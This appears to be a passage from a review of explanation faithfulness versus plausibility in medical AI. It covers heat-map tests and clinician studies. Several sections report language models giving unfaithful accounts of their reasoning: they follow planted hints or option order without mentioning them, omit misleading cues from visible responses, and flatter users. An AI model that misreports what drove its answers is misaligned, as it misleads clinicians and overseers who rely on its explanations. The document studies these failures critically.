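The result depends heavily on the assumption that she is always 80% accurate on the films where she rejects the AI's answer. A film that the AI misreads, perhaps because it is blurred or the disease is at an early stage, may well be hard for her too. Suppose she would get only 60 of the AI's 300 wrong films right, and 1,540 of the other 1,700. Her overall accuracy is still 80%. But if she accepts 95% of the AI's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, the number of correct final answers falls from 1,803 to 1,722, or 86.1%. If she would get all 300 wrong and 1,600 of the others right, the total is 1,695, slightly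 below the AI's own score. She couldn't then beat the AI whichever answers she accepted, because it would already be right on every film that she could get right. A suspicious-looking explanation could still prompt her to ask a colleague or order another test, which the theorems don't cover.

The word "never" in the first theorem depends on the same assumption. Suppose the radiologist accepts 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, but the answers she rejects are mostly on films she understands unusually well. If she gets 190 of the 200 films with rejected answers right, the total is 1,720 right answers, or 86%, which beats the AI. This could happen if she notices faults mainly in explanations of familiar cases, so that plausibility is related to her own accuracy but not to the AI's.

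In a yes-or-no task, the figures also hold only if "reject" means that she ignores the AI and gives her own answer, which may be the same. If it means that she chooses the opposite answer, her rejections are right exactly when the AI is wrong. Accepting 95% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones would then make her right 88.25% of the time.

### Choosing explanations for approval

Developers often have several explanation methods to choose from, and choosing the one that reviewers approve most often can make a model's faults harder to find without improving the model. In the example of the 100 pneumonia models, the radiologist approved 74% of the maps from the tool that usually showed what the model relied on, and 100% of those from the tool that always highlighted the lobe. A developer who picked the tool with the higher approval rate would discard the only one that could reveal the 20 models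 relying on the label.

The same can happen once doctors are using a system. Jin and colleagues imagine an AI that is right 90% of the time and an explanation method whose greater plausibility leads doctors to accept another 5% of its answers, or 50 more in 1,000 cases. If plausibility is unrelated to correctness, about five of those 50 will be wrong, and doctors will have accepted them because the explanations were convincing. But the other 45 will be right, so the net effect on patients depends on what the doctors would otherwise have decided.

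Jin and colleagues tested whether plausible explanations make doctors agree with an AI by reanalysing a study in which 35 neurosurgeons classified brain tumours as high or low grade. For each of 25 MRI scans, the surgeon gave a first opinion, saw the AI's grade with a heat map, and made a final decision. The surgeon also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the map matched their clinical judgment. The mean rating was 6.45 for the 649 final decisions that agreed with the AI and 3.82 for the 95 that did not. After adjusting for how hard each scan was, Jin and colleagues estimated that surgeons agreed with the AI 94% of the time when they rated the map above 5, and 77% otherwise.

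They interpret the difference of 17 percentage points as an effect of plausibility. But a surgeon who had already judged a tumour to be high grade would probably both agree with an AI that gave the same grade and approve of its map. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that agreeing with the AI differs from accepting its advice, and that the study could not separate the two. Their adjustment for difficulty doesn't solve this problem, because two surgeons can have different first opinions of the same scan. A more informative analysis would include only the surgeons who disagreed with the AI at first, and test whether they changed their minds more often when they rated its map highly.

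A separate analysis compared 16 post hoc explanation methods on five neural networks that graded the same kind of tumour. The networks had an average accuracy of about 89% and differed only in their random starting values. Each method produced heat maps for the five networks' predictions on 74 test cases, giving 370 maps per method. The analysis defined a map's plausibility as the share of its important features that fell inside a tumour outline drawn by people. It counted a map as misleading if its plausibility was more than 0.75 higher than the probability the network gave to the correct grade. For example, a map with 90% of its important features inside the outline was misleading only if the network gave the correct grade a probability below 15%.

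The methods whose maps were more plausible on average also tended to produce more misleading maps. The rank correlation across the 16 methods was 0.84 (1 would mean identical rankings). This is partly due to the definition, since a method whose maps never score above 0.75 can't produce any misleading ones. But most of the predictions were right, so a method could have achieved a high average even if its maps for wrong predictions scored low. The correlation suggests that methods with more plausible maps for right predictions generally had more plausible maps for wrong ones too.

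The 16 methods also differed in faithfulness. Jin and colleagues found the same tendency among five methods with similar, relatively high faithfulness scores, but say that five are too few for a statistical test. All the data come from one type of tumour and one kind of network, so they illustrate the danger but don't show how common it is.

### Changing the model or changing the explanation

Jin and colleagues don't object when developers train the model itself to use the features that experts consider important. If a developer penalises a pneumonia model for relying on anything outside the lungs, the model may learn to ignore the hospital's label, and the maps then look better because the model has improved. If the developer instead keeps the same model and switches to another mapping tool, the maps may look just as good, but the model still uses the label.

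A plausibility score can't distinguish these two improvements. Jin and colleagues therefore want any increase in plausibility to come from training the model, and they want faithfulness tests to be the basic requirement for every explanation method. A developer who reports that radiologists prefer the new maps should also say whether the model has changed.

This separation is much harder to make with language models, because the same model usually produces both the answer and the reasons. Older systems sometimes had a separate text generator trained on explanations written by people. Jacovi and Goldberg cited such a generator as an example of plausibility without any guarantee of faithfulness, because it learned what human explanations sound like.

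*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) extends the argument to modern language models. These models learn from huge amounts of human writing, including many well-argued explanations. Developers then often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people judge the model's responses and further training makes the kinds of response they prefer more likely. These people can see whether the written reasons are clear and sensible, but they usually can't see what produced the answer, so an unfaithful explanation that reads well can get as much approval as a faithful one. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the demand for user-friendly systems may make explanations more plausible but less faithful.

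In one example, based on a test by Turpin and colleagues, a model had to say whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible. Option A was "implausible" and option B was "plausible". The model chose B and explained that throw-ins are a common part of football. When the options were swapped, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that goalkeepers or defenders usually take throws, not midfielders. The order of the options evidently affected the answer, but neither explanation mentioned it. Someone who saw only the first explanation would have had no reason to object.

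This example shows that a model can give unfaithful reasons, but not that training on human approval caused this. Agarwal and colleagues present a reasoned warning, but they don't measure faithfulness before and after such training. Training for approval might leave faithfulness unchanged, or even improve it if the judges could spot false accounts. Their argument does establish that approval gives a developer no reason to expect faithfulness to improve.

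Jacovi and Goldberg think the pursuit of plausibility is also an ethical problem. A person who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, and may need to discover that it was wrong. A system built to be convincing serves a different goal. Jin and colleagues add that pursuing plausibility may eventually destroy the trust it was meant to create. They argue that lasting trust depends on being able to predict when a system will fail, which is harder if its mistakes come with convincing explanations. They support this with theories of trust between people, but have no data on how doctors' trust in an AI changes over time.

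### What plausibility can still do

Defenders of plausibility reply that an explanation nobody can understand is useless, even if it is faithful. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, keeps plausibility as one of its criteria because it makes explanations easier to interpret and accept. Greater acceptance is a doubtful benefit if the answers may be wrong, but ease of interpretation is a real one. For example, a radiologist can understand a highlighted lobe at once but can learn nothing from a scatter of bright pixels.

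Jin and colleagues agree that plausible features help people understand an explanation, but deny that they are necessary. In their example of telling bees from flies, a text description made an image highlight understandable even though the highlighted area did not match the features a person would choose. A map that highlights the corner of an X-ray may likewise puzzle a radiologist until a caption tells her that the model relied on the hospital's label. She can then understand the explanation, even though the label is a bad reason to diagnose pneumonia. A developer who measured only plausibility would give the explanation no credit for being understandable.

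Some practitioners object only to false statements. One of the AI experts whom Meske and colleagues interviewed distinguished between generative AI saying something false and adding something correct that was not part of the original classification. A correct addition might help the radiologist understand pneumonia, but if the system presents it as the model's reason, it makes a false claim about the model.

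Plausibility can also be useful when more plausible explanations tend to accompany correct answers, as the second theorem implies. Jin and colleagues accept this use, and recommend measuring plausibility to predict some benefit to users. A hospital could have radiologists rate explanations for a set of films with known diagnoses, without telling them which of the AI's answers were right. If right answers got clearly higher ratings, a low rating on a new film would be a useful warning. Using ratings this way would require such a test, and the result would hold only for the models and patients tested. It would be evidence about the AI's answers, but it would not show that the explanations were faithful, since even Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary tool that highlights random words could pass the test.

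*From Plausible to Actionable*, a July 2026 position paper by Elize Herrewijnen and colleagues, also keeps a role for plausibility in evaluating the reasons that language models give for their own answers. Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to consider who is judging, because a doctor may spot flawed reasoning that a layperson finds convincing. They also want researchers to accept several valid explanations where experts can reasonably differ, instead of comparing every explanation with a single reference.

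However, they are wary of high ratings. They attribute some of these explanations' plausibility to *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with or flatter their users. If a doctor mentions that she suspects pneumonia, the model may give her reasons for pneumonia, and her approval would partly reflect her own suggestion.

Herrewijnen and colleagues think more attention should go to actionability, or how well an explanation supports a decision. This resembles the view that an explanation need only be a justification people can check, and they recommend treating a model's reasons as arguments for people to evaluate. But they also insist that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. These two positions are hard to combine if the model has already chosen a diagnosis. They fit together better in the paper's medical example, where the model presents evidence for and against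 several diagnoses and leaves the decision to the doctor. The model then makes no decision that its arguments could misrepresent, although its selection of evidence could still be biased. The paper is an opinion piece, and nobody has yet tested its proposals with users.

It also raises a difficulty for Jin and colleagues' demand that faithfulness tests come first. Perturbation tests are hard to interpret because a language model may change its answer when a comma is missing, or answer differently when asked the same question twice. It may also keep its answer after a tester removes the words its explanation cited, because it is relying on something it learned in training. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that an unchanged answer can be a sign of an unfaithful explanation, but they don't think a single run is enough to establish this. A tester would at least need to repeat each question and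 make some irrelevant changes for comparison. If removing "fever" from a patient's notes changes the diagnosis in 30 runs out of 100, and removing a comma changes it in 28, the test shows very little about whether the model relied on fever.

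## Whether approved explanations match what the model does

A radiologist would always approve the maps from a tool that highlights the correct lobe regardless of what the model used. Researchers can detect such a tool by erasing what the model learned and checking whether the map changes. If the map barely changes, it can't be describing what the model learned.

### Maps from a scrambled model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into two tests that researchers still use. The first compares a trained network's saliency maps with those from an untrained copy with random weights. The second compares them with those from a copy trained on shuffled labels, so that in a pneumonia dataset the label "pneumonia" would no longer correspond to any particular kind of film. In both tests, the maps should differ substantially.

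The maps from some popular methods hardly changed. Guided Backprop and its variants were among the least sensitive, and their maps looked very like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without any model or training data. On a chest film, an edge detector might trace the border of a dense opacity neatly. A radiologist could easily approve the result, even though the edge detector made no diagnosis to explain.

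Medical researchers now sometimes run the first test on their own maps. *LAYER* (2025), which presents a method for finding the tissue layers that matter in a type of low back pain, reports a pass because the average size of the saliency scores fell significantly when the researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones. But a map can become fainter everywhere and keep its shape, so a lower average does not by itself show that the map highlights different tissue after the change.

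A 2026 veterinary study, *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, is more informative because one of its explanation methods failed a randomisation test. When the researchers randomised only the last block of the network, the predicted class changed in between a third and two thirds of the images, but the maps from a method called LeGrad stayed almost the same, with correlations above 0.93. A vet could have received nearly the same map as the explanation for two different diagnoses. The LeGrad maps did change once the researchers had randomised the whole network, and another method, which combined gradients with the network's activations, passed the test. No veterinary specialist assessed any of the maps, whereas in most of the validation studies described earlier, specialists approved the explanations but the researchers did not run this kind of test.

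A tool can pass this test and still produce wrong maps. For example, a faulty tool might highlight the region the model relied on least. Scrambling the model changes which region that is, so the tool's map changes and it passes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist for feature attributions, treats the test as a minimum. Under the checklist, a method that is largely insensitive to the model's weights should not by itself support strong claims about the model's reasoning, and researchers should also report a measure of faithfulness and a measure of stability.

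A failed test can also be hard to interpret, because the result depends on how much of the network researchers randomise. According to *Unifying VXAI*, they may randomise all the weights at once, one layer at a time, or cumulatively from either end. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) describes a test on everyday photographs that randomised only the last three layers. One method's maps hardly changed (the rank correlation was about 1.00), but some similarity was expected because the earlier layers were intact and still responded to the same shapes. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of test has important shortcomings and use it only alongside others.

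### Covering what the map highlights

Perturbation tests address faithfulness more directly. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* applied one to seven saliency methods on a breast MRI classifier. The researchers hid parts of the scan 5% at a time, starting with those the saliency map ranked highest, and recorded the model's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly. They scored each run by the area under the confidence curve, so a lower score is better.

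Most of the maps tied to a particular diagnosis marked the lesion in malignant cases, so a radiologist would have had little reason to prefer one method to another. Their faithfulness scores nevertheless differed, and the differences depended on how the researchers hid each part of the scan:

| Order of removal | Painted black | Painted white | Filled with the scan's lowest value | Removed from the model's calculation |
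|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |

With black patches, the best maps barely beat a random order, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. The "black" value was far outside the range of any real scan in the test set, so the model's confidence probably fell because the image was so strange, regardless of where the patches were. The researchers prefer the method in the last column, where the model skips the hidden parts altogether and the maps' scores differ clearly. If they had used only black patches, they might have concluded that none of the maps was better than chance.

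The classifier was right only 57% of the time on a difficult three-way task, and the methods may rank differently on stronger models. Its poor accuracy doesn't excuse an unfaithful map, however, because even a weak model has a decision process that a map can describe.

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, tried to build cases in which they knew what the model had used. They started with chest X-rays on which experts had boxed a finding, and asked a model whether that finding was present. They kept a case only if it passed three checks:

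1. The model answered correctly.
2. When image-editing software removed the finding from the box, the model changed its answer.
3. When the software altered the rest of the film instead, the model kept its answer.

This left 3,940 cases across six models. In each case, the experts' region was also the region the model needed, so a faithful map should have marked it. None of the 11 existing methods marked it reliably. When the models answered directly, the best existing method's average overlap with the box was 39% on one dataset, 23% on the second and 14% on the third. One method scored highest on two of the datasets by highlighting very large areas that covered almost the whole box and a lot of irrelevant film.

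A radiologist who saw these maps might conclude that the models had relied on the wrong part of the image, even though they had used the same finding she would have used.

Only 2.3% of cases passed all three checks for one general model, and 4.9% for a version of it with medical training. Some of the other cases were wrong answers, and the editing software may not always have removed every trace of a finding. Still, with rates this low, it is unsafe to assume that a model with the right answer relied on the region a specialist would mark.

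Xiong and colleagues also propose their own method, MedFocus, which blanks out anatomical regions one at a time, and some in groups, to find which matters most to the model's output. Its average overlap was 38%, well above the existing methods. But it can choose only from a list of anatomical regions, so it can't identify a hospital's label as the reason for a diagnosis. At best it would report that no region stood out and return the whole image. The benchmark wouldn't penalise this, because it contains only cases where the model used the right region.

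In MedFocus, blanking out a region also worked better than replacing it with realistic tissue, which gave an overlap of 32%, so the more natural edit is not always the better test.

### Removing the reasons a language model gives

Researchers can test written reasoning by changing the question it refers to. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps. The researchers then replaced the part of the question that one step referred to with "REDACTED" and asked again. For example, if a model writes that a patient's recent travel suggests malaria, hiding the travel should at least sometimes change the diagnosis.

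Removing a step changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps. GPT-5 had answered 92% of the original questions correctly, Gemini 89% and Claude 86%. The removals lowered accuracy by an average of two percentage points for GPT-5, five for Gemini and one for Claude.

Afolabi and colleagues add that removing steps helped more often than it harmed, which they take as likely evidence of unfaithfulness. This claim is weaker than it sounds because it compares rates, and GPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to correct. Their figures imply that removing steps made the answer wrong about 5% of the time on the 92 questions GPT-5 had got right, and corrected it about a third of the time on the other eight. More answers became wrong than became right, so accuracy fell. For Claude and Gemini, the difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

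The second experiment tested whether the models would pick up an irrelevant pattern. The models saw three worked examples in which the right answer was always option B, then a question with a different right answer. They chose B only 1% or 2% of the time.

The researchers influenced the models much more when they added a line to the question stating that a particular option was correct. When that option was wrong, GPT-5 chose it 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 points. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned this hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in about half of these cases, but usually followed it anyway. The researchers searched for mentions with a text pattern and may have missed some subtle ones.

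This is the study's clearest evidence of unfaithful reasoning. The hint changed the answer in most cases, and two of the three models did not mention the hint in their reasons. A reader who saw only the explanation would see an argument for the wrong option and could not tell that the answer had come from the hint.

Five physicians separately rated the models' replies to 30 patient questions from the Reddit forum r/AskDocs for consistency, accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm. They flagged an invented fact in one of 450 ratings and a silently corrected error in eight. Physicians can judge all of these qualities without knowing how the model reached its reply, although Afolabi and colleagues describe the review as an assessment of faithfulness.

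The hints and redactions were in the exam questions, which the physicians did not review. The study therefore shows that models often give unfaithful reasons and that physicians found few faults in a different set of answers, but not that physicians approve unfaithful reasoning. To test that, the researchers would have had to show physicians the explanations the models wrote when given wrong hints, which would also have given a false-approval rate.

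### Reasoning the reader doesn't see

Many current models write a long working text, or *reasoning trace*, before a shorter response to the user. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, compared how often the trace and the response mention a misleading cue. They added either a made-up clinical claim or a bare assertion of the wrong answer to 8,627 medical questions. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the false claim and 49% after the assertion. An assertion attributed to an authority raised the rate of wrong choices by 71 percentage points, compared with four points for one attributed to the patient.

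On a subset of 1,153 questions, the reasoning traces mentioned the cue in 81% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the type of cue, while the visible responses mentioned it in 7% to 90%. GPT-5.4's responses left out the bare assertion 87% of the time. Companies usually withhold the full trace of their best models, so a specialist normally has to judge the response, which is more likely to omit what influenced the answer. With guidance on what to look for, software that checked for corrupted decisions caught 78% of them from an open model's traces, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but it never caught more than 32% from the responses.

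The written steps can affect the answer even when they don't mention the cue. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 traces in which a small open model had reached the wrong answer without mentioning the cue. They pasted the start of each trace onto the same question with the cue removed, and let the model finish. The longer the pasted part, the more often the model gave the wrong answer. When the cue had been a false clinical claim, the model gave the wrong answer at least half the time once they had pasted about a third of the trace. With bare assertions it took nearly three quarters, though some of that late rise may just reflect models' tendency to settle on an answer near the end.

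The steps in these traces helped produce the answer, but the traces omitted what had led the model to reason that way. Researchers disagree about whether to call such reasoning unfaithful. The omission matters to a doctor either way, because she would want to know that the diagnosis came from an unsupported line in the patient's notes.

### Two larger audits

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected about 364,000 answers from 14 models on four medical benchmarks. They edited both the questions and the reasoning. In one question about prevention, they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", but Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and chose the same drug.

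For the main measure, the researchers changed a patient's age or sex, negated a clinical finding, or reversed a word such as "mild". They then checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the new detail and whether the answer changed. The table gives the results for the 11 open models. Two of the four figures were calculated by subtraction.

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
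| **Reasoning mentioned the new detail** | about 8% | about 3% |
| **Reasoning did not mention it** | about 73% | about 17% |

Xu and colleagues emphasise the 73% (72.9% before rounding), which they call the chain-decoupling rate. This rate doesn't measure unfaithfulness, because keeping the original answer was usually reasonable. Two board-certified clinicians re-examined 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. If a model ignored a patient's new age because age made no difference, an explanation that leaves out age is accurate. The mountain sickness example is different because the reasoning there misstates the question. The 17% is more worrying than the 73%, since in those cases the edit changed the answer and the reasoning didn't mention the new detail.

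Two further tests suggest that the written reasoning contributed little. In one, the researchers cut the reasoning short, deleted or reordered steps, or replaced a key term, and had the model continue from there. The median change in accuracy across the 14 models was about zero. In the other, nine open models answered without writing any reasoning, and their median accuracy was about the same as with it. But the models still had the full question in both tests, so they could have worked out the answer again from scratch.

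Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it doesn't drive the final answer. They point out that this is a weaker claim than unfaithfulness, which would also require the text to misdescribe what did drive the answer. Decorative reasoning might still help a doctor check the answer, as supporters of the justification view would expect.

The open models are small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and their rates ranged from 26% to 96%. The researchers had stored only the answers from the three commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5), so the main measure doesn't cover them. The 73% is therefore weak evidence about the strongest current systems. The clinicians didn't rate any explanations. They judged the edited questions and 75 changed answers, and both considered ten of those changes clinically harmful.

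The other audit, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested six models on 150 exam questions. Each model listed the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one at a time. The answer changed for 23.3% of the concepts. The rate was 21.2% when the model's answer was correct and 39.8% when it was wrong. The researchers conclude that models often reach right answers through shortcuts and then cite plausible reasons.

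If so, a specialist should be especially careful when a correct answer comes with sensible reasons. But figures in the same study suggest a simpler explanation. The researchers also reworded each question without changing its clinical content, which should not have affected the answers.

| Model | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer changed after harmless rewording |
|---|---|---|
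| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 33% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 30% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 10% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |

For three of the six models, harmless rewording changed the answer at least as often as removing a supposed reason for it. Rewording is the larger edit, since it affects the whole question. Even so, OpenBioLLM's 28% is hardly evidence that it relied on the concepts it cited.

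An unsteady answer changes after almost any edit, so this test gives it a high faithfulness score. The researchers found that the score was lower when a model gave the same answer each time they repeated a question (correlation −0.47). Wrong answers are probably less steady than right ones, which could produce much of the gap between 21.2% and 39.8%. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to compare removal with rewording separately for right and wrong answers.

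### Evidence that an explanation can be both

An explanation can be both plausible and faithful. In *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, Lu and Ma (2024) tested six attribution methods on models that classified the sentiment of film reviews, the intent of short requests and the topic of newsgroup posts. They compared the methods' word rankings with GPT-4's. GPT-4 stood in for human experts after its rankings had correlated well with those of one NLP researcher (0.71 to 0.86). Two methods, Shapley values and LIME, generally scored best on faithfulness. On the reviews and requests, their four most important words also matched GPT-4's more than 60% of the time.

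That overlap overstates the agreement, because the texts averaged only seven to nine words and four words chosen at random would have matched about half of GPT-4's. The correlation with GPT-4 over the full rankings was weak. The two methods also had an advantage on the faithfulness measures, because they alter the text and measure the effect on the prediction, which is close to what those measures do.

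The newsgroup posts, which were longer, provide a better argument. Lu and Ma tested the faithfulness of words that GPT-4 had chosen from these posts without access to the model's workings. On one measure, where higher is better, GPT-4's words scored 0.58 for one of the two models, so the words that looked important to a well-informed reader did matter to that model. Shapley values scored 0.89, and the gradient and attention methods scored between 0.13 and 0.44.

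Lu and Ma's result makes sense for topic labelling, where the subject words are often most of the available evidence. A chest X-ray also contains labels, borders and other things that can predict the diagnosis, so a radiologist's view of what matters is a less reliable guide to what the model used. The result shows that an explanation a knowledgeable reader agrees with can also be faithful to the model, but no medical specialist took part, and it doesn't establish how often this happens in medicine.

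Results differ even between similar tests. Option order had little effect on the three models Afolabi and colleagues examined, but GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 38.8 points when Xu and colleagues shuffled the options. A hospital can't assume that a faithfulness result for one model or task will hold for another.

### What perturbation tests can miss

The most serious problem with removing one reason at a time is that reasons overlap. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia whenever a patient has at least two of four signs: fever, cough, crackles in the lung and an opacity on the chest X-ray. A patient has all four, and the model's explanation cites all four. If a tester removes any one sign, three remain and the diagnosis doesn't change. It changes only if the tester removes three at once. The explanation therefore scores zero out of four, although it accurately lists every sign the model used.

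For this reason, Afolabi and colleagues accept that their 10% is a lower bound. Removing cited facts in combination would help, but four facts can be removed in 15 ways and ten in 1,023. Each removal also needs several runs if the model's answers vary.

A worked example in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* may show the problem. A newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and the model diagnoses DiGeorge syndrome. When the researchers removed the facial features, the answer stayed the same, so they counted those features as unused. But the heart defect also points to DiGeorge syndrome, and the model may have used both the facial features and the heart defect.

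Edits to text can also be as unnatural as black patches on a scan. If a tester replaces a fact with the word "REDACTED", the model may respond to the sign that something is missing rather than to the loss of the fact. Afolabi and colleagues cite earlier work in which redaction behaved much like other ways of hiding text, but they don't rule out some effect. If the tester deletes the words instead, the sentence may stop making sense, or other details may reveal the missing fact. For example, if the tester deletes a patient's age, a mention that she lives in a nursing home still indicates that she is probably old.

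Many exam questions are public, so a model may also keep its answer because it remembers the question from training. The test would then correctly show that the stated reasons weren't decisive, but we would learn little about how the model handles a new patient.

Researchers have no direct record of a model's reasons to settle such doubts. Even the reference cases that Xiong and colleagues built depend on perturbation. Their only evidence that a model needed the boxed region is that its answer changed when they edited that region.

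## Whether specialists notice bad explanations

Researchers have to alter inputs and repeat runs to judge whether an explanation is faithful, and even then they can't be certain. A doctor on a ward usually sees a single explanation once and has to decide what to do about the patient. Several experiments have tested how doctors respond to bad explanations, but the explanations were bad in different ways, and a doctor who catches one fault may miss another.

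### Three failures

Take the pneumonia model again, with its heat map over a chest X-ray.

| Failure | In the X-ray example | What the radiologist would have to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice with a convincing explanation | The patient doesn't have pneumonia, but the map covers a cloudy area in the lobe | The diagnosis is wrong |
| A faithful explanation of a bad model | The map covers the hospital's label because the model relied on it | The model is using something irrelevant |
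| An unfaithful explanation of any model | The map covers the lobe, but the model relied on the label | The map doesn't describe the model |

Her training helps her notice a wrong diagnosis because she can read the film herself. It also helps with the map of the label, if she understands what the map implies and acts on it. It helps little with the unfaithful map, because the film, the diagnosis and the map could all look the same if the model had relied on the lobe.

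Unfaithful explanations can look ordinary to a specialist. On one medical question in *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Claude's explanations always cited the patient's vital signs, even though these had little effect on its answer. A doctor would have no reason to object to that citation.

### Doctors who could see a faithfulness score

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) tested unfaithful explanations by telling people how faithful each one was. They recruited 22 doctors and 22 computer science students, who imagined that a company or regulator had hired them to help decide which models to recommend. In the medical task, participants classified four chest X-rays, each showing either lobar pneumonia or a collapsed lung. After classifying each X-ray, they saw a heat map for a model's prediction and rated the model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

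Each map came with a score between 0 and 1, which the researchers had explained beforehand. The score measures how closely the explanation, used as a simple model, imitates the real one. If the two give the same or a similar output on 19 of 20 slightly altered versions of a film, the score is 0.95. The four maps covered every combination of a high or low score with a sensible or irrelevant area of the film. Han and colleagues told participants that each map came from a different model and that every model was 97% accurate.

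They repeated the exercise with butterflies. In one task, only the students learned to tell male monarchs from females, so the doctors were the laypeople. In another, both groups learned to tell monarchs from a similar species. The table shows how much each feature of the explanation raised a model's average rating.

| Comparison | Doctors, X-rays | Students, X-rays | Doctors, butterflies they knew nothing about |
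|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible rather than irrelevant area, high score | 1.81 | 0.23 | −0.10 |
| Sensible rather than irrelevant area, low score | 1.11 | 0 | 0.25 |
| High rather than low score, sensible area | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| High rather than low score, irrelevant area | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.80 |

A high faithfulness score means that a heat map is a good guide to the model, so doctors should prefer a model whose map covers the right area. They did, by 1.81 points. When the score was very low, meaning that the map revealed almost nothing about the model, a map that covered the right area still raised their rating by 1.11 points. The low score reduced the map's influence by about 40%, when it should have removed nearly all of it. One doctor wrote that the heat maps were "more important than any F value stats", meaning the faithfulness score.

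After a short lesson on butterflies, the computer science students also gave higher ratings to models whose maps covered the right area, even when the score was low, so this preference didn't require medical training.

Han and colleagues conclude that specialists base their trust on whether an explanation fits their knowledge, and laypeople on whether it is faithful. The evidence for the claim about specialists is stronger, because the students barely responded to the score on X-rays, while only one of the four lay comparisons that varied the score was statistically significant (0.80, for doctors judging butterflies).

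The doctors didn't completely ignore the score on X-rays either. When the map looked sensible, a high score raised their rating by 0.82 points (*p* = 0.0026). This result isn't significant after correction for the study's 36 tests, but the correction is strict and the sample is small. (The paper gives the corrected threshold as 0.0001, but 0.05/36 is about 0.0014, which its results follow.) On average, the score affected the doctors about as much on X-rays as on unfamiliar butterflies. Their knowledge of X-rays added a strong response to the highlighted area.

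The groups were already small, and the researchers filtered them further. They kept only specialists who had classified all four images correctly and, they say, only laypeople who had classified all four wrongly, which someone guessing would do one time in 16. But the test statistics imply that about 20 of the 22 doctors stayed in the butterfly analysis, so the filter was probably looser than the paper says.

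The models were also imaginary. Han and colleagues drew the heat maps in Adobe Illustrator and assigned extreme scores, such as 0.05 and 0.95. Real maps are messier, and a score of 0.6 would be harder to interpret. But the doctors had the help of a faithfulness score, which hospital software doesn't normally display. If a sensible-looking map still influences doctors who can see its low score, it will probably influence them at least as much without the score.

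Participants rated the model, not the explanation, and the promised 97% accuracy gave them a reason to recommend any of the models. The results therefore don't give a false-approval rate for explanations, although they are among the most direct evidence on how specialists treat unfaithful ones. In a related study from law, Lakkaraju and Bastani found that misleading explanations raised law students' trust in an unfair bail model.

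### Heat maps that pointed to the wrong thing

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians would notice a bad model if the explanation showed them what was wrong with it. Their randomised survey, published in *JAMA* in 2023, included 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure. Each description gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and the clinician assessed whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

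According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the first two cases had no AI prediction and gave a baseline accuracy of 73%. The next six came with an AI prediction, and the last came with advice from an imaginary colleague. For the AI cases, 226 clinicians saw heat maps along with the predictions and 231 saw only the predictions.

Some of the models were deliberately biased, including one that gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one of this model's heat maps, which highlights bones and other areas outside the lungs, because bone density is a sign of age. The map correctly indicated a problem with the model, and a clinician who heeded it would have ignored the prediction.

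| Change in accuracy from baseline, in percentage points | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 points that clinicians lost when using the biased model, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that patients did not have (lower specificity). Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had made the flawed explanations obvious and expected clinicians to notice them.

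Diagnostic accuracy alone can't show why the warnings failed. Some clinicians may not have looked closely at the maps. Others may have seen the bright bones without realising that the model was estimating age, or understood the fault but still given some weight to the prediction. Jabbour stresses the need to understand what an explanation means, but training people to read heat maps would help only if the clinicians had failed to understand them.

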